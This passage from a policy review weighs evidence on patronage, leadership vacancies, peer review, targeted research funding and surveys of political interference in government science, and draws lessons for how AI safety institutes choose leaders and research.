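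Richardson and colleagues estimate that an agency's rating falls by about 0.29 in the first year of a vacancy, 0.18 in the second and only 0.06 in the third, on a scale from about −2 to 1.4. They suggest that staff and outsiders eventually treat a long-serving stand-in as permanent. Unexpectedly, agencies that had changed leaders more often received slightly higher ratings once the study accounted for the length of the vacancy. Agencies that matter more to a president may both change leaders more often and get more help, but the study did not test this.

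These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, in which career managers outscored appointees in the Bush administration's grades. Agencies without a confirmed appointee get lower ratings, even though career officials often serve as their acting heads. The most likely explanation is that acting heads expect to leave sooner. The career chiefs in Lewis's data had been in their posts for an average of 38 months, while the acting agency heads in Piper and Lewis's study served for about ten or eleven months.

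An acting head who expects to leave soon has little reason to begin a long reform. Richardson and colleagues give the example of the federal personnel office, which processed retirement claims by hand in an abandoned limestone mine. When Kathleen McGettigan, an experienced career official, became its acting director in January 2021, she could expect to serve only until the Senate confirmed someone else. Automating the claims would have taken years and required help from hundreds of agencies, whose staff had reason to wait for her successor.

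The National Institutes of Health was near the top of these ratings, and several other scientific and technical agencies were in the top ten. But neither study estimated the effect of vacancies on science agencies separately, and both covered only the years up to mid-2020. The dismissals and vacancies at American science bodies since 2025 are too recent to have had much effect on publications, which often appear years after the work begins. This research doesn't cover the US centre, because its director doesn't need Senate confirmation, but the centre's quick changes of leader create a similar uncertainty for staff.

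### Patronage in the British Empire and the Royal Navy

All the American studies compare different agencies under different people, so unmeasured differences could affect their results. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2018) compares each official with himself, using the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. For much of that time, the minister in London responsible for the colonies could choose governors as he pleased, and he often had social ties to some of them.

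As Xu's 2017 working paper explains, a colonial governor could be connected to his superior one year and unconnected the next because a different politician had taken over in London. These changes of minister were nearly random, since governments rarely fell because of one governor's performance. Comparing a governor's connected and unconnected years removes lasting differences in talent or character.

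Under patronage, British colonial governors were more likely to be promoted to a higher-paying colony when they were connected to the minister. Once there, connected governors granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Both the promotion advantage and the performance gap disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments, even though the social ties still existed.

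Xu's measure of performance is awkward because taxes that pleased London were not necessarily good for the people who paid them. A governor who taxed a colony less might have helped its inhabitants, although his lower investment is harder to defend. In *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, Xu (2019) found that countries that had more patronage governors are less able to raise taxes today. He wrote for a World Bank blog that connected governors who served after patronage was abolished had no such effect.

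The governors' case suggests that experts can perform worse if a personal tie to the minister makes their careers feel safe. An excellent researcher who directs an AI institute could take fewer risks or work less hard because the minister is an old friend.

Patronage can also work well. Voth and Xu's *Patronage for Productivity* (2019) studied more than 5,800 officers whom the Royal Navy promoted to its top ranks between 1690 and 1849. Those with family ties to the admirals in charge of promotion did better in battle than those without. The admirals varied a great deal, and some promoted weak relatives, but most chose on merit.

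An admiral had probably seen his nephew sail, and could lose a battle if he chose a bad captain. The minister for the colonies knew much less about how a governor would behave thousands of miles away, and suffered less if the governor did badly. This suggests, though Voth and Xu did not test it, that a minister's freedom to choose is safest when she can judge the candidates and will suffer from a mistake. Few ministers can judge AI researchers, and a missed danger might not emerge until after the minister has left office.

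### Close elections in Brazil

In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco studied the effects of a change in a town's ruling party. Brazilian mayors can replace many town employees, including the heads of municipal schools. The researchers compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. When a few votes decide an election, the result is close to random, so the two groups of towns should be alike in most other ways.

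After a change of party, municipal schools had more new heads and teachers. Pupils' test scores there were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores did not fall in local schools outside the mayor's control, so a wider change in the town probably did not cause the drop.

The estimate is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the American ones, but it combines the effects of new heads, new teachers and perhaps new policies. The study therefore can't show how much harm a school would suffer if it lost only its head. The estimate also comes from towns with close elections, which may differ from places where one party always wins.

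Guillermo Toral, in *How Patronage Delivers* (2024), argued that political appointment also has benefits in Brazil. A school head whom the mayor trusts can get resources more easily, and the mayor can more easily check how she uses them. Part of the harm after an election may therefore come from breaking that connection. UK AISI claims a similar advantage from its place inside government and could lose some of it whenever a new minister takes over.

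### Scholars in charge of universities

None of these studies covers organisations that mainly produce research. Amanda Goodall's *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009) comes closer, as a study of 55 British universities. She measured each vice-chancellor's standing as a scholar by lifetime citations, adjusted for field, then looked at how the university performed in later rounds of the government's research assessment.

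Universities with more highly cited leaders went on to improve more. Goodall also interviewed 26 university heads to find out why scholars might lead research better. One possibility is that they recognise good work and find it easier to demand it from others. In a later study with John McDowell and Larry Singell, she followed 169 heads of economics departments at 58 American universities over fifteen years. Departments tended to produce more research after appointing a highly cited head.

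Leaders were not randomly assigned in either study. Goodall measured leaders' scholarship before their universities' results, which makes it less likely that success attracted distinguished leaders, but an improving university can attract one before its improvement appears in the ratings. Both studies mostly compare stronger scholars with weaker ones, so they provide little evidence on whether a scientist would run an institute better than a capable official.

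### Favouritism among scientists

Scientists who choose their own leaders may also favour their friends. Raymond Fisman, Jing Shi, Yongxiang Wang and Rong Xu tested this in *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (2018) by studying elections to China's two leading academies, one for science and one for engineering, in which existing members choose new ones.

Candidates who shared a hometown with a member of the selection committee were 39% more likely to be elected, a relative increase that would raise a 10% chance to about 14%. Committee members changed between elections, so the researchers could compare candidates from the same place in years with and without a tie. This comparison accounts for the possibility that some cities produce better scientists, though it is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

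The whole advantage of a hometown tie arose at the stage where the committee met in person. Among the scientists who won election, those with a tie were half as likely as the others to have published a high-impact paper. This is evidence against the explanation that members knew more about candidates from their own town and could spot talent that others had missed, because the connected winners should then have been at least as strong as the rest.

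Election to an academy improved a scientist's chance of leading a university and was associated with about $9.5 million more in annual funding for the scientist's institution. Favouritism in these elections could therefore influence who ran research elsewhere and how it was funded. The academies are an imperfect example of self-governance because the Chinese government has considerable influence over the country's science, but scientists cast these votes.

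*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015), by Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues, examined a national system in Spain that chose members of promotion panels by lottery, so whether a candidate had a connection on the panel was partly a matter of luck. Having a supervisor, co-author, colleague or other close contact on the panel raised a candidate's chance of promotion by about half. The later careers of the people promoted suggested that favouritism explained part of this effect, while some panel members with looser ties may have used what they knew about candidates to choose well.

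Replacing a minister with a panel of scientists could therefore exchange one kind of patronage for another. The risk is probably high in a field as small as AI safety, where excluding everyone with a tie to a candidate might leave nobody who understood the work. A panel could instead include specialists from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, and publish each member's connections.

### Which causes the studies separate

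The table lists what each study comes closest to measuring, and what else may have affected its result.

| Study | Closest to measuring | What else may have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Political or career appointment | Experience, length of stay, difficulty of the job |
| Gallo and Lewis | Work for a campaign or party | Credentials, which agencies received such people |
| Piper and Lewis | Time without a confirmed leader | Weak agencies may find it harder to attract leaders |
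| Richardson and colleagues | Time without a confirmed leader | The president's interest in the agency |
| Xu | Personal tie to the minister | Connected governors received different colonies |
| Akhtari and colleagues | Change of governing party | New staff at every level, new policies |
| Goodall | Leader's standing as a scholar | Whether the university was already improving |
| Fisman and colleagues | Personal tie to the selectors | Strengths that publications don't show |
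| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Personal tie to the selectors | Better knowledge of the candidate |

None of these studies isolates the effect of the power to dismiss a leader at will. The fixed terms in the American programme data come closest, but they don't reliably prevent dismissal, and their apparent benefit disappeared in the most trusted scores. A proper test would need to compare institutes that choose equally expert directors in the same way but have different rules for removing them.

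The studies also provide little evidence about how a respected AI researcher would perform if a minister appointed them to a long and secure term. Most of the political appointees in the American data stayed only briefly, and many had never worked in the bureau they ran, so their lower scores are a poor guide to that case. Nor do the studies show that such a director would be independent, because they all measure performance.

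## Studies of research chosen by officials and by peers

Research funders mostly choose projects in one of three ways. In peer review, outside specialists score the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until its money runs out. Some agencies instead give the decision to a programme manager, usually a technical expert, who reads the specialists' opinions but may overrule them. Politicians can also choose, either by asking an agency to study a topic or through an earmark, which sets money aside for a particular purpose. A few funders pick promising scientists instead of projects and let them work on what they like.

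Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that better ways of finding and supporting productive scientists would be worth billions of dollars in research funding. But most of the evidence on how to choose comes from grants to outside scientists, largely in American medicine.

### What reviewers' scores predict

Peer review of American research proposals began as an aid to managers. In the 1940s, a grants manager at the Office of Naval Research who received a proposal near the limits of his expertise would mail a copy to a colleague, then telephone for an opinion. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) report in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that political pressure later led federal agencies to give reviewers more influence over funding decisions.

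The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, has long relied on panels of scientists to review grant applications. One to three members read each application first, and the panel rejects nearly half of the applications without further discussion. The panel debates the rest, and then all the members score them anonymously. The NIH averages the scores and ranks each application against others from the same panel, on a percentile scale from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). It then funds applications roughly in that order.

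Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether these rankings predict results, using 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Famous scientists tend to get good scores and also write highly cited papers, so the scores of a panel that rewarded only fame would still appear to predict results. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers and grants, experience, and university.

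After these adjustments, a ranking about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. The reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

Although a panel can improve a large collection of grants, its rankings are still a poor guide to any single grant and can be badly wrong about many of them. The average grant led to papers with 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, far less than the standard deviation of 574.

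Other researchers have found less evidence that the scores predict performance. Goldstein and Kearney cite a 2016 reanalysis of the same data by Fang and colleagues, who found that scores predicted performance only among the top percentiles. Lauer and colleagues found no association at one NIH institute once they allowed for the size of each grant. Li and Agha also found the strongest relationship among the best-scored proposals, so the studies disagree less than they appear to. Reviewers seem better at recognising outstanding proposals than at ranking good ones.

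These comparisons all cover only grants that the NIH funded, since a rejected proposal produces no papers to count. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that panels systematically rejected applications with high potential, because among funded grants, better scores went with more high-impact papers. But if reviewers dislike one kind of proposal so much that it hardly ever gets funded, these data would not reveal the mistake.

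Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012), in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, tested whether reviewers dislike novel proposals in an experiment at a leading medical research university. They recruited 142 faculty members to judge 150 proposals and randomly assigned about fifteen to each reviewer, so that the harshest reviewers didn't systematically receive the most novel ideas.

Boudreau and colleagues found that a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked on average 4.5 percentile points lower, and that doubts about feasibility explained less than half of this penalty. If a funder supports only the top 10% of proposals, a drop of that size from the 8th percentile, counting from the top, to 12.5 would leave a proposal unfunded.

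When the study appeared in a journal in 2016, Times Higher Education reported that reviewers preferred moderately novel ideas and gave low marks to both very novel and unoriginal ones. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, said that reviewers misunderstood ideas from outside their established ways of thinking. A low mark for a strange idea isn't always a mistake, since many strange ideas fail, and the experiment didn't measure what the ideas would have led to. But the result is a warning for AI safety, where reviewers who have spent years studying what one chatbot says to one user might mark down a proposal to study how hundreds of copies of a model behave together.

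### Managers who can overrule reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, funds energy technologies that companies consider too risky. It copied its methods from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and the U.S. Code requires the director to be "especially qualified" by professional background to manage such research.

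Below the director, technical experts serve as programme directors for renewable three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a technical problem, such as making cheaper batteries for electric cars, and invites proposals. Outside reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 5 on criteria such as scientific merit, and applicants can reply to the criticisms. The programme director then recommends which projects to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees.

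ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, so Goldstein and Kearney could use proposals from 2009 to 2015 to compare the projects it chose with those that peer review would have chosen. Programme directors had selected about half the funded projects despite low scores.

Programme directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers had called "creative". They were also more likely to fund a proposal when the reviewers disagreed about it, particularly if at least one reviewer loved it. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 1. The first has the higher average, 4 to about 3.7, but a programme director might decide that the reviewer who gave the second proposal a 1 had missed its point. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that ranking proposals by a simple average works against novel ideas, because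 these rarely get consistently high marks.

The low-scoring projects did as well as the others on short-term measures such as publications, patents and signs of commercial interest. Either the programme directors had useful information that the scores didn't capture, or the scores were weak predictors of success. Ignoring the scores did no visible harm, but it didn't visibly improve results either, and the agency's purpose is to find rare breakthroughs that may take decades to appear. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe how the high-scoring proposals that programme directors turned down would have performed. They disclosed that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

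Li and Agha found a similar pattern on a small scale at the NIH. About 1% of the grants in their data had rankings worse than 50 and would normally have received nothing, but officials funded them. These grants did better than their scores suggested. Officials made such exceptions rarely, and probably carefully, so the result doesn't show that they would do as well if they made every decision.

In both agencies, programme staff were the ones who overruled the reviewers. ARPA-E's programme directors also don't spend long careers at the agency, so they gain little by making safe choices. ARPA-E is a poor precedent for a minister who wants to pick projects herself, because she would lack the programme staff's expertise. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that ARPA-E's model suits research with a practical mission on young technologies that have much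 room to improve. Methods for testing AI models fit this description quite well.

### Freedom to choose the topic

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, funds its scientists for longer than the NIH does and with fewer conditions. NIH grantees face short review cycles, must say in advance what they will deliver, and may lose their funding if a project fails. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) asked in *Incentives and Creativity* whether these differences affect what scientists discover.

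Hughes chooses exceptional people, who would probably do well under any system. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished NIH scientists. They used propensity-score weighting, which estimates from each scientist's record how likely Hughes was to choose them, then counts some scientists more heavily so that the two groups have similar records.

In this invented example, Hughes funding has no effect. Of 200 scientists, 100 had strong earlier records and 100 had weaker ones.

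| Earlier record | Hughes investigators | NIH scientists | Later hit papers per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Weaker | 20 | 80 | 1 |

A simple comparison would make the charity look very successful. Its investigators average 3.25 hit papers each, against 2 for the NIH scientists, but only because a larger share of them had strong records to begin with. To correct for this, a researcher weights each scientist by one divided by the probability of ending up in their group. A strong scientist had a 40% chance of staying with the NIH, so each of the 40 who did counts as 2.5 people, for a total of 100. Each of the 80 weaker NIH scientists counts as 1.25, also for a total of 100. The same calculation turns the Hughes investigators into 100 strong and 100 weaker scientists. Both groups then average 2.5 hit papers.

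Azoulay and colleagues combined this with a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much each group changed over time. If Hughes investigators went from three hit papers to five while similar NIH scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one extra paper, the Hughes gain of two minus the NIH gain of one.

After these corrections, Hughes investigators still produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and the direction of their research suggested they were exploring new ideas. A review on the blog Nintil calls the effect "huge" and perhaps too good to be true. It also expresses doubt that the model would work as well beyond a small elite, a concern Azoulay shares.

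Weighting can correct only for differences that researchers can measure. If Hughes's selectors noticed promise that didn't yet show in a scientist's record, some of the apparent benefit of freedom comes from good selection. Hughes investigators get more time and more tolerance of failure as well as more freedom, so the study can't show which of these helps most. It also doesn't compare research chosen by scientists with research chosen by ministers, because NIH grantees usually propose their own projects too.

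### Topics that politicians ask for

Members of Congress regularly use the annual bills that fund the NIH to ask for research on particular diseases, requests known as soft earmarks. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers cites a 2015 finding by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat that the NIH often awarded grants for research on these diseases through targeted calls, which reserve money for proposals on a specified topic. NIH staff told Myers that congressional offices often reinforced the requests with phone calls and visits.

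Hegde and Sampat also found that lobbying by patients' groups was a main reason for these requests. The groups lobbied more for diseases that caused more illness and offered better scientific opportunities, so political pressure followed need to some extent. This may not happen in AI safety, because the people whom a future AI accident would harm can't easily organise before it happens, while AI companies can hire lobbyists now.

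The NIH can soften a political request when carrying it out. When Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call for defences against many dangerous microbes. Officials also write targeted calls for their own reasons. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used them for neglected fields and for risky work that might do poorly in ordinary peer review. Such calls can therefore offset some of the reviewers' bias against novelty.

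### The price of changing direction

A government can reserve money for a topic, but scientists still have to apply for it. Myers (2020) estimated how much extra money it takes to draw them away from their usual work. He measured how closely each scientist's publications matched the aims of each targeted NIH call for applications, then looked at who applied. Of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, roughly one in 1,800 resulted in an application.

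Closeness to a scientist's earlier work affected applications far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. Myers used the trade-off between closeness and money to estimate that moving a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation would require a fourfold rise in expected funding.

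One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her easiest next project might be a dengue vaccine in monkeys. She would need four times as much money to be equally willing to test a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reported that the fourfold increase in the working paper was an extra $1 million a year. This implies that funding rises from about $333,000 a year to about $1.33 million. Suppose a government has $40 million a year for a field and gives a grant to everyone who agrees to take part.

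| What the government wants | Cost per scientist per year | Scientists for $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Work on topics the scientists prefer | $333,000 | 120 |
| Work one standard deviation away | $1.33 million | 30 |

Redirecting all 120 scientists would cost the government $160 million a year. Real scientists also have to compete for the money, so they consider their chance of winning as well as the size of the award. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Myers (2019) calculated that a scientist would need an expected award of roughly $4 million to change 30% of her work, such as a certain $4 million or a one-in-four chance of $16 million. The targeted calls he studied offered only about $2 million to $3 million each, shared among the winners.

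The example probably overstates what a government would pay, because a call for proposals mostly attracts scientists who already work on similar topics. In Myers's data, targeted awards were only about 8% larger than ordinary awards in the same area and year. A government can therefore expand a topic cheaply if many scientists already work on related ones. It will pay most for research on a danger that almost nobody studies, where outside direction would often be most useful.

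Targeted funding can still be worthwhile. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners of targeted grants published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Myers concluded that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. But the changes faded after four to five years, so a government that wants a lasting new field has to keep funding it or train people who have chosen it from the start.

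### Political appointees and American grants

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that gave political appointees a larger role in choosing which research to fund. It told each agency head to have senior appointees review new funding calls and discretionary grants, for which the agency can choose the recipient. Agencies may still use peer review, but appointees must treat it as advice and may not routinely defer to it. Where applicable, the grants must advance the president's policy priorities.

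ARPA-E's programme directors can overrule reviewers, but its record offers little support for letting senior appointees do the same. The directors are specialists who choose among proposals for a problem they have studied closely. A senior appointee may have to judge grants across a whole agency, and the order does not require her to understand the science. She could improve a set of grants by noticing a public need that the reviewers had ignored, but she could also reject a sound study because its likely result would embarrass the president.

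An executive order can't repeal the law that requires peer review of NIH research applications. But that law doesn't require the agency to fund applications in the order reviewers ranked them, so appointees have considerable room to choose among approved proposals. A later president could also revoke the executive order without Congress.

The order's effect on the quality of research will take years to measure. Li and Agha counted publications for five years after each award, and the same count for grants awarded in 2026 would end in 2031. Even then, researchers would have to separate the order's effects from the effects of the administration's many grant cancellations in the same period. They could learn something sooner by comparing reviewers' scores with the final awards, as Goldstein and Kearney did, if agencies gave them access to both.

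### From grants to an institute's own staff

The NIH both funds outside scientists and employs its own, as an interview in Statecraft explains. More than 80% of its budget supports outside research. Nearly all the evidence comes from that outside research, so the findings apply most directly to the grants that UK AISI gives to outside researchers. UK AISI's reviewers may well share the medical reviewers' distaste for very novel ideas, and a specialist in another field will need a good reason to switch to AI safety.

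An institute's manager can assign staff a new topic without offering them larger grants. Myers attributes the difficulty of switching topics partly to equipment, since a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, and partly to scientists' knowledge and preferences. An AI institute can use the same computers to study cyberattacks and persuasion, so switching should require less spending on equipment. But an expert on viruses can't immediately become an expert on computer security when a minister changes the agenda. Staff who dislike a new topic can also leave for an AI company, taking their expertise with them.

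ARPA-E is the closest of these funders to an AI safety institute. It employs experts for limited terms under a politically appointed director, and UK AISI's 24-month contracts are fairly similar. But an ARPA-E programme director uses reviewers' scores to help her choose among other people's proposals, while the head of a testing team may be choosing among her own team's ideas. An institute could ask a few outside experts to score its planned tests before it decides. If a model is due for release in three weeks, the institute may have time only for a phone call to a colleague, as at the Office of Naval Research.

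The freedom that Hughes gives its investigators would suit an institute's longer studies better than its urgent tests. A researcher studying why models deceive people may need several years and some failed attempts. But a team that has to report on a new model within days can't switch to a question it finds more interesting.

Studies of research grants measure success mainly by publications, citations and patents, which miss a testing institute's confidential findings. They may also understate how much political control affects independence. A government that dislikes a university scientist's findings can refuse her next grant, but she usually keeps her job and can still publish. If she works for an AI safety institute, the government may be able to end her contract and keep her report unpublished.

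## Surveys of government scientists about political interference

Government scientists can use an anonymous survey to mention reports they wrote that the government kept unpublished, which publication counts miss. A campaign group in the United States and a trade union in Canada have run the best-known surveys. They cover scientists working on subjects such as pollution, medicines and fisheries, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety institutes.

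### American agencies in 2018

The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns against political interference in American science, and by 2018 it had surveyed federal scientists nine times. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked for the group, analysed the ninth survey in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*. Iowa State University ran it in February and March 2018. The survey went by email to 63,248 people at sixteen agencies, and 4,211 (6.7%) answered.

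The analysis focuses on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), three agencies of the Interior Department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table shows the share of respondents who reported each problem.

| Agency | Head in early 2018 | Influence of political appointees among the greatest barriers to science-based decisions | Political interests hindered science-based decisions | Money or staff time moved away from contentious work | Avoided climate change without an explicit order |
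|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Senate-confirmed appointee | 60% | 83% | 65% | 31% |
| Interior | Senate-confirmed appointee | 40% | 58% | 57% | 26% |
| CDC | Career official | 21% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| NOAA | No confirmed head | 17% | 42% | 28% | 16% |
| FDA | Senate-confirmed appointee | 10% | 32% | 20% | Not asked |

The last column measures self-censorship, meaning whether scientists said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, though nobody had explicitly told them to. At the EPA, 124 people said they had, but slightly more said they had not. The CDC's low figure may mean only that few of its scientists study the climate.

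Scientists at some agencies had become more afraid to speak up. At the EPA, the share of surveyed scientists who said they could not openly express concerns about their agency's work without fear of retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018. At the Fish and Wildlife Service, it rose from 29% to 36% over the same period. But at the FDA, it fell from 36% in 2006, under George W. Bush, to 22% in 2018.

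Most respondents outside the EPA still said their agency followed its scientific integrity policy, the written rules that protect research from interference. Goldman and colleagues suggest that many were thinking of their career colleagues, whom they trusted more than the appointees above them. Such policies also mainly govern the conduct of scientists and other career staff, so an appointee could act in ways scientists thought improper without breaking them.

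### The same question under two presidents

The Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed scientists at six agencies again in September and October 2022, under Joe Biden. It invited 46,616 scientists, and 1,828 (3.9%) answered. Its *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) reports that 26% of respondents said someone had asked or told them to omit politically contentious words from their scientific work. It also reports that 16% said they had been ordered to avoid contentious topics, and 23% said they had avoided contentious topics or terms without being ordered to. The question behind the 23% figure was much broader than the 2018 question about climate change, so the two self-censorship figures are not comparable.

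The question about omitting words was the same in both years.

| Agency | Told to omit words, 2018 | Told to omit words, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 30% | 36% |
| EPA | 37% | 31% |
| FDA | 14% | 25% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| NOAA | 16% | 21% |
| Department of Agriculture | 23% | 15% |

The simple average of the six agencies is about 25% in both years, even though the same scientists' morale seemed to have improved a great deal. Only 5% of EPA respondents in 2018 thought their office had recently become more effective, compared with 51% in 2022. Part of the explanation may be that agencies edit contentious words under any government. The question also doesn't show who gave the instruction or why, so a White House official who removes "climate change" from a report and a cautious manager who replaces a provocative phrase with a neutral one would both count.

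The FDA's apparent rise from 14% to 25% is weak evidence that censorship increased there, because only about 2% of the FDA scientists the group invited in 2022 responded.

### Canada before and after a change of government

Canada's federal scientists complained in the early 2010s that Stephen Harper's Conservative government was "muzzling" them. For example, officials would not let Kristi Miller, a fisheries department scientist, publicly discuss a salmon study she had published in *Science*. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the union that represents most of these scientists, hired a polling company to find out how common such cases were.

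*The Big Chill* (2013) reports a survey of members of the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union. Pollsters invited 15,398 members in June 2013, and 4,069 (26%) took part. Nine in ten respondents said they could not speak freely to the media about their work. In addition, 37% said that managers or public relations staff had stopped them in the previous five years from answering a question from the public or the media that they had the expertise to answer.

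Respondents also reported how often anyone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to exclude or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document. The union's headline figure was 24%, which combines "often" (6%) and "sometimes" (18%). Another 19% answered "rarely", so 43% had received such a request at least once. But the question covered requests from businesses, campaigners and other departments as well as from managers and political staff. For managers and political staff alone, the figure was 19%.

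Of the Canadian respondents, 48% knew of cases in which their department had suppressed information and so misled the public, companies, the media or officials. This figure doesn't show how many scientists had their own work suppressed, because several respondents may know of the same case. If a department with 500 scientists suppresses one report and 240 of them hear about it, 48% know of a case.

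Harper lost the October 2015 election. His successor, Justin Trudeau, instructed his science minister to make sure government scientists could speak freely about their work. In spring 2016 the government issued a new communications directive that let scientists speak publicly about their own field without being designated as spokespeople, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s Commitment to Open Science*.

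PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* reports on a second survey, which ran in May and June 2017. PIPSC invited 16,377 people, and 3,025 (18.5%) answered. The share who said they could not speak freely to the media had fallen from 90% to 53%.

The improvement is large, but more than half still felt constrained a year after the rules changed. Managers may have kept their old habits, or scientists may not have trusted the new rules to last. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the directive from the effect of ministers who wanted it to work. Neither change altered how departments chose their leaders.

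### What the missing answers could change

PIPSC described its 2013 results as accurate to within 1.6 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. That margin covers only chance variation in a random sample, so it holds only if the 11,329 people who didn't answer would have answered much like those who did.

The Canadian question about altered documents shows how much the results depend on this assumption. Of the 4,069 people who took part, 24%, or about 977, said they had received such requests often or sometimes. If *q* is the corresponding share among the 11,329 people who were invited but did not take part, the true share among everyone invited is (977 + 11,329 × *q*) / 15,398.

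| Share among those who didn't answer | True share among everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 12% | 15% |
| 24% | 24% |
| 48% | 42% |
| 100% | 80% |

The first and last rows are extreme, but all the rows between them are plausible. The headline figure could be too high, because scientists with a grievance have more reason to spend twenty minutes on a survey, or too low, because frightened scientists may delete the email.

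The Union of Concerned Scientists ran the 2018 American survey, and people who agree with the group were probably more willing to respond. But officials at the EPA, the Fish and Wildlife Service and NOAA told some staff not to take part, and some respondents thought colleagues were too nervous to do so. The EPA's staff list had no job titles, so many invitations there probably went to non-scientists, which would make the response rate among scientists look lower than it was. Goldman and colleagues accept that their results don't represent federal scientists as a whole.

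The same calculation gives a much wider range for the 2022 American survey. The 456 people who said someone had told them to omit words were about 1% of everyone invited. If everyone who didn't answer had the same experience, the true share would be 97%. Hundreds of scientists reported this kind of censorship, but the survey provides little evidence of how common it was.

Comparisons between years are more reliable if the same kinds of people answer each time. The Canadian results more likely reflect real improvement than a change in who answered, especially since the government had rewritten the rule that scientists were complaining about. Non-response could in theory explain the whole improvement, since the true share who felt unable to speak freely could have been anywhere from 24% to 97% in 2013 and from 10% to 91% in 2017, but that would require a drastic change in who chose to answer.

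### Surveys since 2025

We found no comparable survey of American government scientists for 2025 or 2026. The closest is the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026), which scientific societies in ecology, evolution and marine science sent to more than 36,000 members in June 2026. The researchers used 977 responses, less than 3% of the number sent. Of the respondents, 51% reported a chilling effect on free speech, but only about 6%, or roughly 60 people, worked for the federal government or had recently done so.

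*Self‑censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting* (Welch and Johnson, 2026) describes a survey of 280 scientists at 131 American universities. About half reported less motivation at work since January 2025. Their answers are a poor substitute for those of government staff, because university scientists are freer to publish.

Other recent evidence comes from documents and testimony. Defend Research's *From anecdote to evidence* (2026) collected accounts of censorship in American public health research from 244 scholarly and news sources. In one account, superiors at the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered scientists not to publish or speak publicly without clearance from political appointees.

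Jenna Norton, who manages grants at the National Institutes of Health, described another method in R&D World's *NIH employees warn of ‘institutionalized destruction’* (2026). An algorithm searched grants for unwelcome words, and staff then had to ask the scientists to change their wording to be paid. Accounts like these can explain how interference works in much more detail than a tick-box question, but they can't show what share of scientists it affects.

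A survey of American agencies now would also miss the people who have left. The number of federal employees in scientific fields fell by almost 118,000 between September 2024 and February 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026). Suppose an agency has 900 scientists, of whom 300 have experienced interference. If 300 scientists leave, including 200 of those affected, the share reporting interference will fall from 33% to 17% (100 of the remaining 600), even though conditions at the agency have not improved.

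### Interference and the choice of leader

Surveys can detect self-censorship, which performance scores and publication records miss. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Attacks on Science Tracker Methodology* (2026) describes how to count individual acts of political interference, but such a count depends on somebody making each act public, and a scientist who drops an idea before writing it down may be the only person who knows she did.

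However, the surveys can't show whether political appointment causes interference. In 2018 the heads of the EPA and the FDA had both been chosen by the same president and confirmed by the Senate, yet 83% of respondents at the EPA said political interests hindered science-based decisions, compared with 32% at the FDA. At the CDC, which a career official led at the time, the figure was 48%. If appointment alone explained interference, the FDA's figure should have been closer to the EPA's and higher than the CDC's.

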